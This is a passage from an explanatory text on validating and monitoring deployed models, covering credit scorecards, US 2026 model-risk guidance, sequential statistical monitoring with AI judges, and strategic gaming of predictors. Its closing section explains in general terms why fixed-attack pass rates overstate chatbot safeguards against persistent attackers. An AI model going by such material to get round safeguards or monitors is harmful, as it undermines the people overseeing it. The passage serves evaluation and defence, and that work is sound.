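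Suppose 4% of the development loans in band 1 were behind at three months and 12% defaulted within a year. If 6% of the new loans in that band are behind at three months, the lender might project a default rate of 18%. This assumes that the default rate will still be three times the share behind at three months, but a recession or a payment holiday could easily change that ratio. The projection justifies examining band 1 now, but it isn't reliable enough to publish as a default rate.

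Once the loans are a year old, the lender can back-test the scorecard. Lenders usually measure discrimination with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so 0% means random ranking and 100% means perfect ranking. The table shows two possible results for the new mix of borrowers, 35/25/25/15.

| | Predicted | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 default rate | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Band 2 default rate | 6% | 9% | 7% |
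| Band 3 default rate | 3% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Band 4 default rate | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| All loans | 6.6% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| Gini | 38% | 39% | 19% |

In result A, borrowers in every band defaulted 1.5 times as often as predicted. The scorecard still ranks them well, so the lender can *recalibrate* it by raising each band's predicted rate, if it expects the higher rates to last. In result B, total defaults are exactly as predicted, but the scorecard has lost half its power to separate good borrowers from bad ones. A lender that checked only the total would miss this. Recalibration can't restore the lost power, so the lender would need to rebuild the scorecard.

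Back-testing also needs enough defaults. If the lender had made only 1,000 loans, band 4 would contain 150. A 1% default rate would mean one or two defaults and a 3% rate would mean four or five, which is too few to tell the two rates apart reliably.

### The applicants who were turned down

A lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, a problem called *selective labels*. If it rejects everyone in band 1, it can't learn from repayment records whether their predicted default rate was too high. For example, people with short credit histories might land in band 1 with a predicted default rate of 12% when only 3% of them would have defaulted.

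Selective labels also affect the published accuracy figure. With the original equal shares, the four-band scorecard has a Gini of 43% among all applicants. If the lender rejects band 1, the Gini among approved borrowers is 34%, although the scorecard and the applicants are the same. The Gini is lower because the riskiest applicants, who were the easiest to tell apart from the rest, are no longer in the data. A lender that compares the Gini for all applicants with the Gini for approved borrowers may therefore wrongly conclude that the scorecard has become less accurate.

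*Reject inference* means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. In one common version, the lender fits a model to approved borrowers, uses it to predict outcomes for the rejected applicants, and adds those predictions to the development data. This assumes that a rejected applicant would have repaid as reliably as an approved one with the same recorded facts. The assumption fails if, for example, loan officers turned people down for reasons they didn't record. Rejected applications are unlabelled data, so the limit described in the previous section applies, and the applications alone can't show how those applicants would have repaid.

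Credit bureau records may show a lender how an applicant it rejected repaid a loan from someone else. But that loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and there is no repayment record for people whom every lender refused. Approving a few applicants at random would provide direct evidence, though some of those loans would go bad.

A new scorecard also changes who gets approved. In *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, Kritzinger and van Vuuren report a scorecard whose Gini among accepted applicants was 36% in the development data and 48% after launch. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an earlier selection process had chosen the first group of accepted applicants, while the new scorecard helped choose the second. When Kritzinger and van Vuuren adjusted the development figure for the *swap set*, the applicants whose decision changes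 under the new scorecard, it rose to 45%, leaving only three of the twelve points of apparent improvement. This result comes from one scorecard, and other changes of scorecard could just as well lower the Gini among accepted applicants.

### The US guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has the reference number SR 26-2. It divides validation, the work of checking that a model performs as expected, into three parts:

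- *Conceptual soundness* concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For a scorecard, a reviewer might ask whether loans from 2022 resemble the loans the bank now plans to make.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. Back-testing is one form of it.
- *Ongoing monitoring* tests whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

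The regulators also call for *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A reviewer who finds result B but can't stop the bank from using the scorecard doesn't meet that definition. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret, as Epic did with its sepsis model. The guidance contains no numerical limits like 0.10 and 0.25, and leaves each bank to set its own.

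The guidance is not enforceable, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to govern such systems under their general risk practices. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

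*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly but objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. The column adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, despite being labelled "guidance". Banks may therefore be wise not to rely too much on that label.

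In April the OCC said that the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". By early December, neither the OCC's *2026 news releases* nor its *2026 bulletins* listed such a request. Regulators had started asking about AI during routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

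In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may adapt their validation to models that change often or give different answers to the same question, and their monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The usual scorecard checks can miss such events, since a PSI or a Gini can look fine while a rare but harmful error becomes more common.

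### What carries over to other AI systems

Any AI developer can use many of these methods. It can record the mix of cases in its test data, compare new cases with it, and recalculate its published figures when the mix changes. It can also decide in advance which results will require action, and give a reviewer the power to withdraw a model. The PSI works for any set of categories, such as the topics of questions people send to a chatbot, although it has the same weaknesses there.

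Back-testing is harder for other fields to copy. A credit scorecard gives the probability of a defined event, the event happens or doesn't by a known date, and the lender has a strong financial reason to record the outcome. Card-fraud detection comes fairly close, because customers dispute many fraudulent payments within weeks, though a company may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools avoided selective labels because the state recorded whether each student graduated. The result of back-testing a sepsis model depends on which definition of sepsis the hospital uses.

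A chatbot that gives advice about debt is even less like a scorecard, because it usually attaches no probability to its answers and its developer rarely learns whether people followed the advice or whether their debts shrank. Having experts grade a random sample of answers is well worth doing, but the grades measure the experts' opinion of the advice rather than how it turned out for the borrower.

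## Testing continuously whether a claim has failed

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot that gives advice about debt, finds that 2% of its answers are harmful, and publishes that figure. After release, the developer pays experts to grade 50 randomly chosen answers a week. It could use the grades to check whether anything has changed since the test, or whether the rate of harmful answers is above the level it promised. These checks can give opposite results, and only the second tests the claim.

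Many teams have no data on outcomes, so they check for change instead. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and note that teams use shifts in inputs or predictions as a stand-in for performance. In healthcare, most developers seem to have no plan to check for either. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

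*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows in simulations that a test for change can be a poor guide to harm. The test raises an alarm when new cases stop looking like a random continuation of earlier ones. It behaved much the same whether a slow drift hardly affected accuracy or did serious damage. When a harmful shift was present from the first day, the test found nothing, because the data didn't change after that. It would also have missed the problem with Workado's AI-text detector if customers had submitted marketing copy from the start.

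### The claim as a hypothesis

A test of the claim itself compares two hypotheses:

H₀ (the claim holds): risk in use ≤ tested risk + margin

H₁ (the claim has failed): risk in use > tested risk + margin

*Risk* here means average loss, which for the chatbot is the share of harmful answers. With a margin of one percentage point, the claim holds if no more than 3% of answers are harmful. Without a margin, even an increase from 2% to 2.01% would eventually trigger an alarm, given enough data. The published claim should include the margin, since a customer who reads "2%" won't guess that the developer tolerates 3%. Alternatively, the developer can promise a fixed ceiling, such as "at most 3%", that doesn't depend on the old test result.

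The test starts from the assumption that the claim holds, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence for it. If experts find 12 harmful answers among 580, the observed rate is 2.1% and no sensible test would raise an alarm, but the data are compatible with a true rate of about 3.3%. To claim that the rate is still below 3%, a developer needs an upper confidence limit below 3%, which requires grading more answers.

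### Repeated looks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once. The chance is higher if the developer tests repeatedly. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, so the claim just holds, testing each month's new grades separately for two years gives a 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, chance of at least one false alarm. If each monthly test instead uses all the grades so far, the tests share data and the chance falls to between 20% and 25%. However, it keeps rising with every test and approaches 100% if the monitoring never stops.

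When one AI model scores an AI product's answers, teams often repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of recent scores whenever a new score arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of scores in one dataset and 67% in another.

If the developer knows in advance how many times it will test the claim, it can divide the 5% among those tests. With 24 monthly tests, each gets a level of about 0.2%. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does this for a fixed number of scheduled reviews of whether a decision already in use is still good enough. But this approach gives no protection if someone runs extra tests between reviews or keeps testing after the last one. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes between limiting the chance of a false alarm by a set date and limiting it over the whole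 data stream.

A *confidence sequence* provides the second kind of limit. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by the condition

P(the interval contains the true value at every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

where t is the number of observations so far and α is the permitted chance of error. An ordinary 95% interval makes this promise for only one sample size, chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the developer can look after every grade and stop whenever it likes.

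The price is a wider interval. For observations whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one simple confidence sequence is

sample mean ± 1.7 × √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / t}

After 1,000 observations, with α at 5%, this gives ±0.13, compared with ±0.06 for an ordinary interval. The ln ln(2t) term accounts for unlimited repeated checks, and grows only from 2.0 at a thousand observations to 2.7 at a million. Howard and colleagues also give a tighter, numerically calculated version that stays within twice the ordinary width as the sample grows 100,000-fold.

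### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to test the hypothesis with a margin:

1. The developer picks a loss with a known maximum, a margin, and a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the limit is 5%, it can allow 2.5% for each of the two bounds below.
2. It uses the pre-release test to calculate U, an upper bound on the tested risk. An ordinary confidence bound will do, because the test has a fixed size.
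3. As graded answers arrive, singly or in batches, it updates L, the lower end of a confidence sequence for the average risk since release.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as L > U + margin.

The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the system's whole life. If the claim holds and both bounds are correct, then L ≤ risk in use ≤ tested risk + margin ≤ U + margin, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. This proof works for any kind of shift, including gradual ones, and for outcomes that arrive late.

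Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested for a 10-point rise in errors. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit off-centre was consistently harmful, though it arguably looks the mildest to a person. Judging the distortions by appearance would therefore have been misleading.

The alarm line depends heavily on the size of the original test. If 20 of 1,000 test answers were harmful, U is about 3.1%, so with a one-point margin the alarm line is 4.1%. A rise to 4% would probably never trigger an alarm, although it is a point above the permitted 3%. With 10,000 test answers and the same harmful rate, the line falls to about 3.3%. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on U.

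Another weakness is that the method tracks the average since release. If the chatbot runs at 2% for a year and then jumps to 4%, the average reaches 3% only after another year. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the risk exceeds a fixed ceiling at any moment. Their method works like a series of bets against the claim. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each graded answer, multiplies it by

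1 + λ × (loss − ceiling)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the developer must set before seeing the grade. With a ceiling of 2% and λ = 1.02, a harmful answer doubles the stake and a harmless one shrinks it by about 2%. If the true rate never exceeds 2%, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm limit at 5%. After 400 answers, 16 of them harmful, the stake is about 24 and the developer has its alarm. With 8 harmful answers it is about 0.08.

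A long good period can slow detection with this method too. If the bet never changes, a year at 2% leaves the stake so close to zero that a jump to 4% would take almost another year to detect. The developer can avoid much of this delay by betting less after losses or by starting new tests along the way.

### Monitoring with few human labels

Expert grades are expensive, so a developer may also have a second language model judge every answer. *Prediction-powered* estimation uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the judge's count:

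corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of all outputs. On the labelled sample, the judge flags 2.8% and people flag 4.1%, so the judge's rate is 1.3 points too low. Adding 1.3 points to the 3.0% gives a corrected rate of 4.3%.

If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise. Suppose people mark 41 of 1,000 sampled answers as harmful and the judge flags 28. If 25 answers are on both lists, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for the human labels alone. Doubling the number of human labels would give about the same precision. If only 10 are on both lists, the standard error is 0.70, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

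In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. They multiply the judge's figures by a weight they set from earlier data, so that a poor judge has little influence. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit, whatever the judge's quality. The proof requires some new human labels at every step.

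In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answer questions from standard test sets. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, and its average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off.

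| Judge | Alarm | Steps after passing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | about 530 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The best judge cut the delay by about a third, and the weaker judges cut it by around a tenth. The gain is useful but modest. Even with GPT-4.1 as judge, the model processed 4,000 questions between the first hard ones and the alarm. The main experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a developer that wanted a 5% chance would wait longer for the alarm.

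The results for image classification were similar. The risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with the correction and 800 with human labels alone. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the period tested. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) reports better results using estimated errors instead of true ones, but any such method needs assumptions that unlabelled data can't confirm.

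Using fewer human labels can also require collecting more outputs. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, identified failed sessions with 82% accuracy. In one comparison, prediction-powered correction reduced the number of true labels needed by about 70%, but the test needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a busy chatbot but not for a hospital with few patients.

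### How long detection takes

The delay depends mostly on how far the rate has risen above the limit. The table shows how many labelled cases a single test needs for a 90% chance of detecting a rise, at a one-sided 5% level, and how long it takes to collect them at 50 labels a week.

| Limit | New rate | Labelled cases | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 2,000 | 40 |
| 2% | 4% | about 580 | 12 |
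| 2% | 6% | about 180 | 4 |
| 3% | 4% | about 2,800 | 57 |
| 3% | 6% | about 380 | 8 |

With a one-point margin added to the 2% limit, a rise to 4% takes over a year to detect instead of twelve weeks. A developer who adds a margin to avoid trivial alarms should therefore check how much it lengthens the delay. The harm before detection depends on how much the chatbot is used. If it gives 100,000 answers a week, a rise from 2% to 4% means about 24,000 extra harmful answers in twelve weeks. Outcomes that arrive late add to the delay, so a lender that waits a year to see defaults would need a year plus twelve weeks to detect the same rise.

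These figures also assume a single test, with all its labels collected after the rise. If the test is one of 24 that share a 5% limit, it needs about 1,060 labels instead of 580. With λ = 1.02 and a stake of 1 when the rate rises from 2% to 4%, the betting method takes roughly 400 labels on average, or eight weeks, though with bad luck it can take longer than the single test.

In practice nobody knows when the rise will start. One remedy, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test after every label and raise an alarm when any test does. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a weaker guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels, where δ is each test's false-alarm limit. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 labels. To guarantee an average of two years (5,200 labels), each stake would have to reach 5,200 instead of 20 before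 raising an alarm, and detecting the rise to 4% would take about 1,100 labels, or 22 weeks.

### Subgroups, ignored alarms and biased samples

An average can stay within its limit while one group of users gets much worse answers. Li simulated a drop in quality on a single topic. A test on all topics together never detected the drop, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic did detect it, but not in every run.

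Separate tests require many more labels, however. If the chatbot's developer splits its 50 weekly labels and its 5% false-alarm limit equally among ten groups, each group gets five labels a week. The betting method would then need about 700 labels to detect a rise to 4% in one group, which would take almost three years to collect. It makes more sense to choose in advance a few groups where errors would do the most harm and label more of their cases. For everyone else, the developer should state that its claim covers only the average.

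Staff may also learn to ignore alarms, especially if most are false. A company that runs monthly 5% tests on 100 products, all exactly at their limits, can expect 120 false alarms in two years. If each product instead has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the company can expect at most five. An alarm is then worth investigating, though staff may still fail to act on it.

Staff have more reason to ignore an alarm when the judge may have changed. Li addresses this by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled answers. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 such answers, and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers, and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected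 the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A developer who keeps adding last year's 1.3-point correction needs this check, but one who continually collects new human labels needs it less, because those labels also correct for a change in the judge.

The most serious objection is that all these guarantees assume the labelled cases represent the rest. Suppose the chatbot's experts can grade only conversations that users agree to share. The 80% of users who agree get harmful answers 2% of the time, and the 20% who refuse, perhaps because their debts are more embarrassing, get them 12% of the time. The true rate is 4%, but the experts will find 2% however many answers they grade, so the monitor will not flag the claim.

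Random selection solves this only if the developer can label the cases it selects. The developer can label some kinds of case more often than others, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Weighting can't correct for users who refuse to share their conversations. If the developer knows nothing about their answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%, so it should restrict the claim to users who share their conversations or find another way to check the rest. Even a complete set of labels can mislead if the model has changed the outcomes they record.

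## Strategic adaptation: when people respond to the model

People who know how a model scores them have a reason to change the facts it uses. A loan applicant can pay off a credit card the week before applying, and a student can put an AI-written essay through a humanizer. This strategic adaptation differs from the changes caused by an outbreak or a recession because the model's own rule determines its direction. A developer can therefore predict some of it, and should expect pre-launch test results to be slightly better than the model's performance after launch.

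### A game between a lender and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features (the facts the rule uses) if they value acceptance more than the money or effort the change takes. The institution wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before the change. For example, children from homes with many books do better at school, but if a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

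Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 600. Approval is worth $52 to each applicant and each extra point costs $5, so anyone up to 10 points short will buy the missing points. The extra points don't make anyone more likely to repay. The lender has 1,000 applicants:

| True score | Applicants | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 590 | 300 | 20% |
| 590–599 | 100 | 40% |
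| 600–609 | 100 | 60% |
| 610 or more | 500 | 90% |

A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or rejects someone who wouldn't.

| Cut-off | Do people buy points? | Approved | Correct decisions | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | No | 600 | 81% | 15% |
| 600 | Yes | 700 | 79% | 21% |
| 610 | Yes | 600 | 81% | 15% |
| 610 | No | 500 | 79% | 10% |

The lender tests its rule on old data, in which nobody had a reason to buy points, and publishes an accuracy of 81%. After launch, people at 590–599 buy enough points to reach 600, and the published figure becomes false. If the lender raises the cut-off to 610, that group can no longer afford to reach it. People at 600–609 now buy points, and the lender approves the same people it approved at the start. Accuracy returns to 81%, but only for as long as applicants keep buying points. On the old data,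 the 610 cut-off would have scored 79%, so a developer who compared the two cut-offs before launch would have chosen 600, which does worse in use.

The lender can look for signs of this in its own records. Applicants have no reason to add more points than they need, so they cluster at exactly 600. Among approved borrowers with recorded scores of 600–609, the default rate rises from 40% to 50%. The same recorded score now goes with a higher risk, which is concept shift.

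Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem: a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Taken literally, the law is too strong, because accuracy in the example falls by only two points. The size of the fall depends on how many people are close enough to the cut-off to find the change worthwhile. The law also covers only part of what *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) calls performative prediction, since a model can change its own data without anyone trying to manipulate it.

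Hardt and colleagues show that an institution can efficiently choose a nearly optimal rule if it knows how much each change costs people and those costs have a simple form, for example when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Without that simple form, finding even an approximately optimal rule can be computationally intractable. Strategic behaviour can also make a rule harder to learn. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a problem learnable from examples can become unlearnable once people respond, even when the costs are very simple.

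### Who pays for the higher cut-off

At a cut-off of 610, the hundred people who score 600–609 spend an average of $27.50 each (if their scores are evenly spread) to keep the approval they used to get for free. Sixty of them would have repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that deserving people would have to bear to be accepted, including those who give up because the cost is too high. In the example, 610 of the applicants would repay, and raising the cut-off adds about $11 to their average cost of approval.

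Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally, provided that a change is harder to make the further it raises a person's apparent chance of a good outcome. An institution that wants a more accurate rule than its original one has to raise the cut-off, which always increases the social burden. But it can choose a cut-off below the most accurate one. An aid agency sorting claims after a disaster might accept some gaming, because the people who most need help are often the least able to produce more evidence.

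The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everyone the same, raising the cut-off adds more to the burden on Black borrowers. Because the cost per point is assumed, the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars. A published accuracy figure doesn't show this burden, because it is 81% both before and after people bear these costs.

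### Gaming and improvement

Some people raise their scores by becoming safer borrowers. Suppose the applicants at 590–599 do this, so that 60% of them would now repay instead of 40%. With the cut-off at 600, the lender approves 700 people and its accuracy stays at 81%, but defaults among approved borrowers rise from 15% to about 19% because the lender now approves more people near the cut-off. Since the default rate at each score is the same as before, this is covariate shift, and the lender can recalculate its figures from the new mix of scores. Raising the cut-off to exclude these applicants would punish them for doing what the lender should want.

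Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference in terms of cause and effect. *Gaming* changes the prediction but not the outcome, while *improvement* changes both. They measure the improvement that a rule brings about as

improvement = average outcome after people adapt − average outcome if they had not adapted

If the applicants who score 590–599 become safer borrowers, 20 more people in 1,000 would repay, an improvement of two percentage points, but if they only buy points, repayment would not improve.

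Ordinary data can't show in advance which of these will happen. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, because its records show that people who contribute more are better programmers. If contributing builds skill, the company's rule will produce better programmers, but if skilled people are simply more inclined to contribute, it will produce more contributions and no more skill. Both explanations fit the records, and collecting more of the same data won't show which is right. Miller and colleagues prove that any reliable way of designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out which features cause which, so designing such rules can't avoid the causal question.

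Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on both what causes the outcome and how hard each change is to make. A rule can therefore encourage improvement even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can still make students learn if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based only on a symptom of the outcome leads people to change its cause. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* that using only causal features can also make predictions less accurate.

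When someone pays down a credit card before applying for a loan, it is hard to tell whether they have become a safer borrower. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives credit utilisation, the share of a card's limit in use, as a feature that applicants may adjust, and notes that such actions can also improve the outcome. Three applicants could each pay off $2,000 and have the same utilisation on the day they apply. One has cut her spending and will keep the balance low, so she is now a safer borrower. Another has used his savings, which lowers his interest payments but leaves him less money for emergencies. The third has borrowed the money from her brother and will run the balance up again next month.

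The lender could check whether the balance returns after it makes the loan. This would catch the third applicant, though too late to affect the decision, and it would miss other kinds of gaming. For example, someone who keeps a spare credit card open for years only because it helps their score has made a lasting change without becoming a safer borrower.

Gaming can make a decision more accurate. If a detector wrongly flags a student's own essay and she rewords it until it passes, she has changed the prediction but not the fact that she wrote it. That is gaming by the formal definition, yet the detector's answer is now correct. The same is true of the applicants at 600–609 who buy points to meet the higher cut-off. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people often use "gaming" as a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. For a performance claim, it is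 more useful to ask whether a given score still predicts the same outcomes than whether people gamed the model.

### US mortgages before the financial crisis

The people who adapt may be the model's users. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders *securitised*, or sold to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. This figure and those below come from a 2009 draft of the study.

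A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out things that don't appear on a form, such as whether the borrower is likely to lose her job. Rajan and colleagues call this *soft information*. Investors who buy loans can't verify it, so they pay according to *hard information*, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore gains little from gathering soft information. If it stops doing so, it will approve some people it would once have turned down, and their hard information will look the same as other borrowers'.

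The interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially among those with low scores, for whom soft information matters most.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and applied it to later ones. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The average credit score of subprime borrowers had meanwhile risen over the whole period, from 611 to 636, so someone monitoring that input alone might have expected fewer defaults. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the errors were larger:

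| Percentage points by which the model underpredicted defaults | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted to all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with actual later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices clearly explain much of the model's error on these later loans. But a large error remains even for a model that uses house prices nobody could have known when the loans were made. House prices also can't easily explain the error on loans made in 2004, because prices were higher two years later than in 2004. Other checks support the view that lenders also contributed. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork on income and assets, where soft information should matter more. For low-paperwork loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low, a model fitted to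 earlier years had an average error near zero.

Borrowers might instead have inflated their own credit scores. If so, scores should have dropped soon after the loan, most often among borrowers with low scores, for whom the model did worst. But Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) casts doubt on securitisation as a full explanation. Kiefer and Mayock tested default models on mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Both standard regression and machine learning models quickly became less accurate on later loans, including those made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think the main reason is that the facts recorded at application stop predicting the later events that trigger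 default. This doesn't refute the earlier study, which found the largest errors where its theory predicted them. But it means a lender can't assume its model is stable just because its staff have no reason to cut corners.

### Field evidence from Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a large field experiment with smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets small loans. Their app recorded how participants used their phones. In some weeks it offered money for a single behaviour, such as sending more texts in the evening, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. In other weeks it offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it predicted that they had, for example, a high income. Some participants were told only what the app was predicting, while others also got the exact formula and a screen with sliders for trying out different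 behaviours.

According to estimates in the online appendix to the latest version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts. Under the researchers' model, the same reward per action would therefore produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra calls. Complex patterns, such as how much texting varied from day to day, were even harder to manipulate. The researchers used these estimates to build rules that rely less on behaviour that is easy to fake.

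When participants knew the formula, the standard rules performed 17% worse on average, and the rules built to withstand manipulation performed 6% worse. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported 23% and 8%, so the size of the drop depends somewhat on the analysis. It also depends on what the rule predicts. The 2026 appendix estimates that disclosing the formula would raise the standard rule's typical error by about 9% for predicting income, but by well under 1% for predicting performance on an intelligence test.

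The experiment shows that people adapt within days to a formula they understand, and that a developer can measure and allow for this before launch. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in real lending. Participants had only a week with each challenge, and the app invited them to change its guess. Real borrowers have longer to learn and can share what they find, but many will never study the formula.

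People often adapt to other systems too, though researchers have seldom measured the effect on accuracy so directly. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Writers also run AI text through humanizers, tools that reword it to avoid detection, so anyone reporting a detector's accuracy should say whether the test included such text.

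### Claims about resistance to misuse

A loan applicant wants a loan and doesn't care whether the lender's accuracy figure is true. But someone who tries to get dangerous help from a chatbot is trying to cause the event that the developer claims is rare. Developers often support such safety claims with a pass rate, the share of a fixed set of attacks that the system resists, but a 99% pass rate doesn't mean that 99% of attackers will fail.

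If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats one failed attempt may never succeed, while someone who learns from each failure may succeed much sooner. A successful attacker can also share the attack with others, who may need no skill to use it. The pass rate on a fixed set of attacks can't show which of these cases applies, because those attacks don't change in response to the system.

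Recent evaluations generally find that safeguards that stop nearly all of a fixed set of known attacks can still fail against skilled people who keep trying. Goodhart's law applies to the test set too, so if a developer keeps adjusting a system until it passes the same attacks, the pass rate will rise faster than the system's resistance to new ones. A fixed set is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

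A claim about resistance to misuse should therefore specify three things that a pass rate leaves out:

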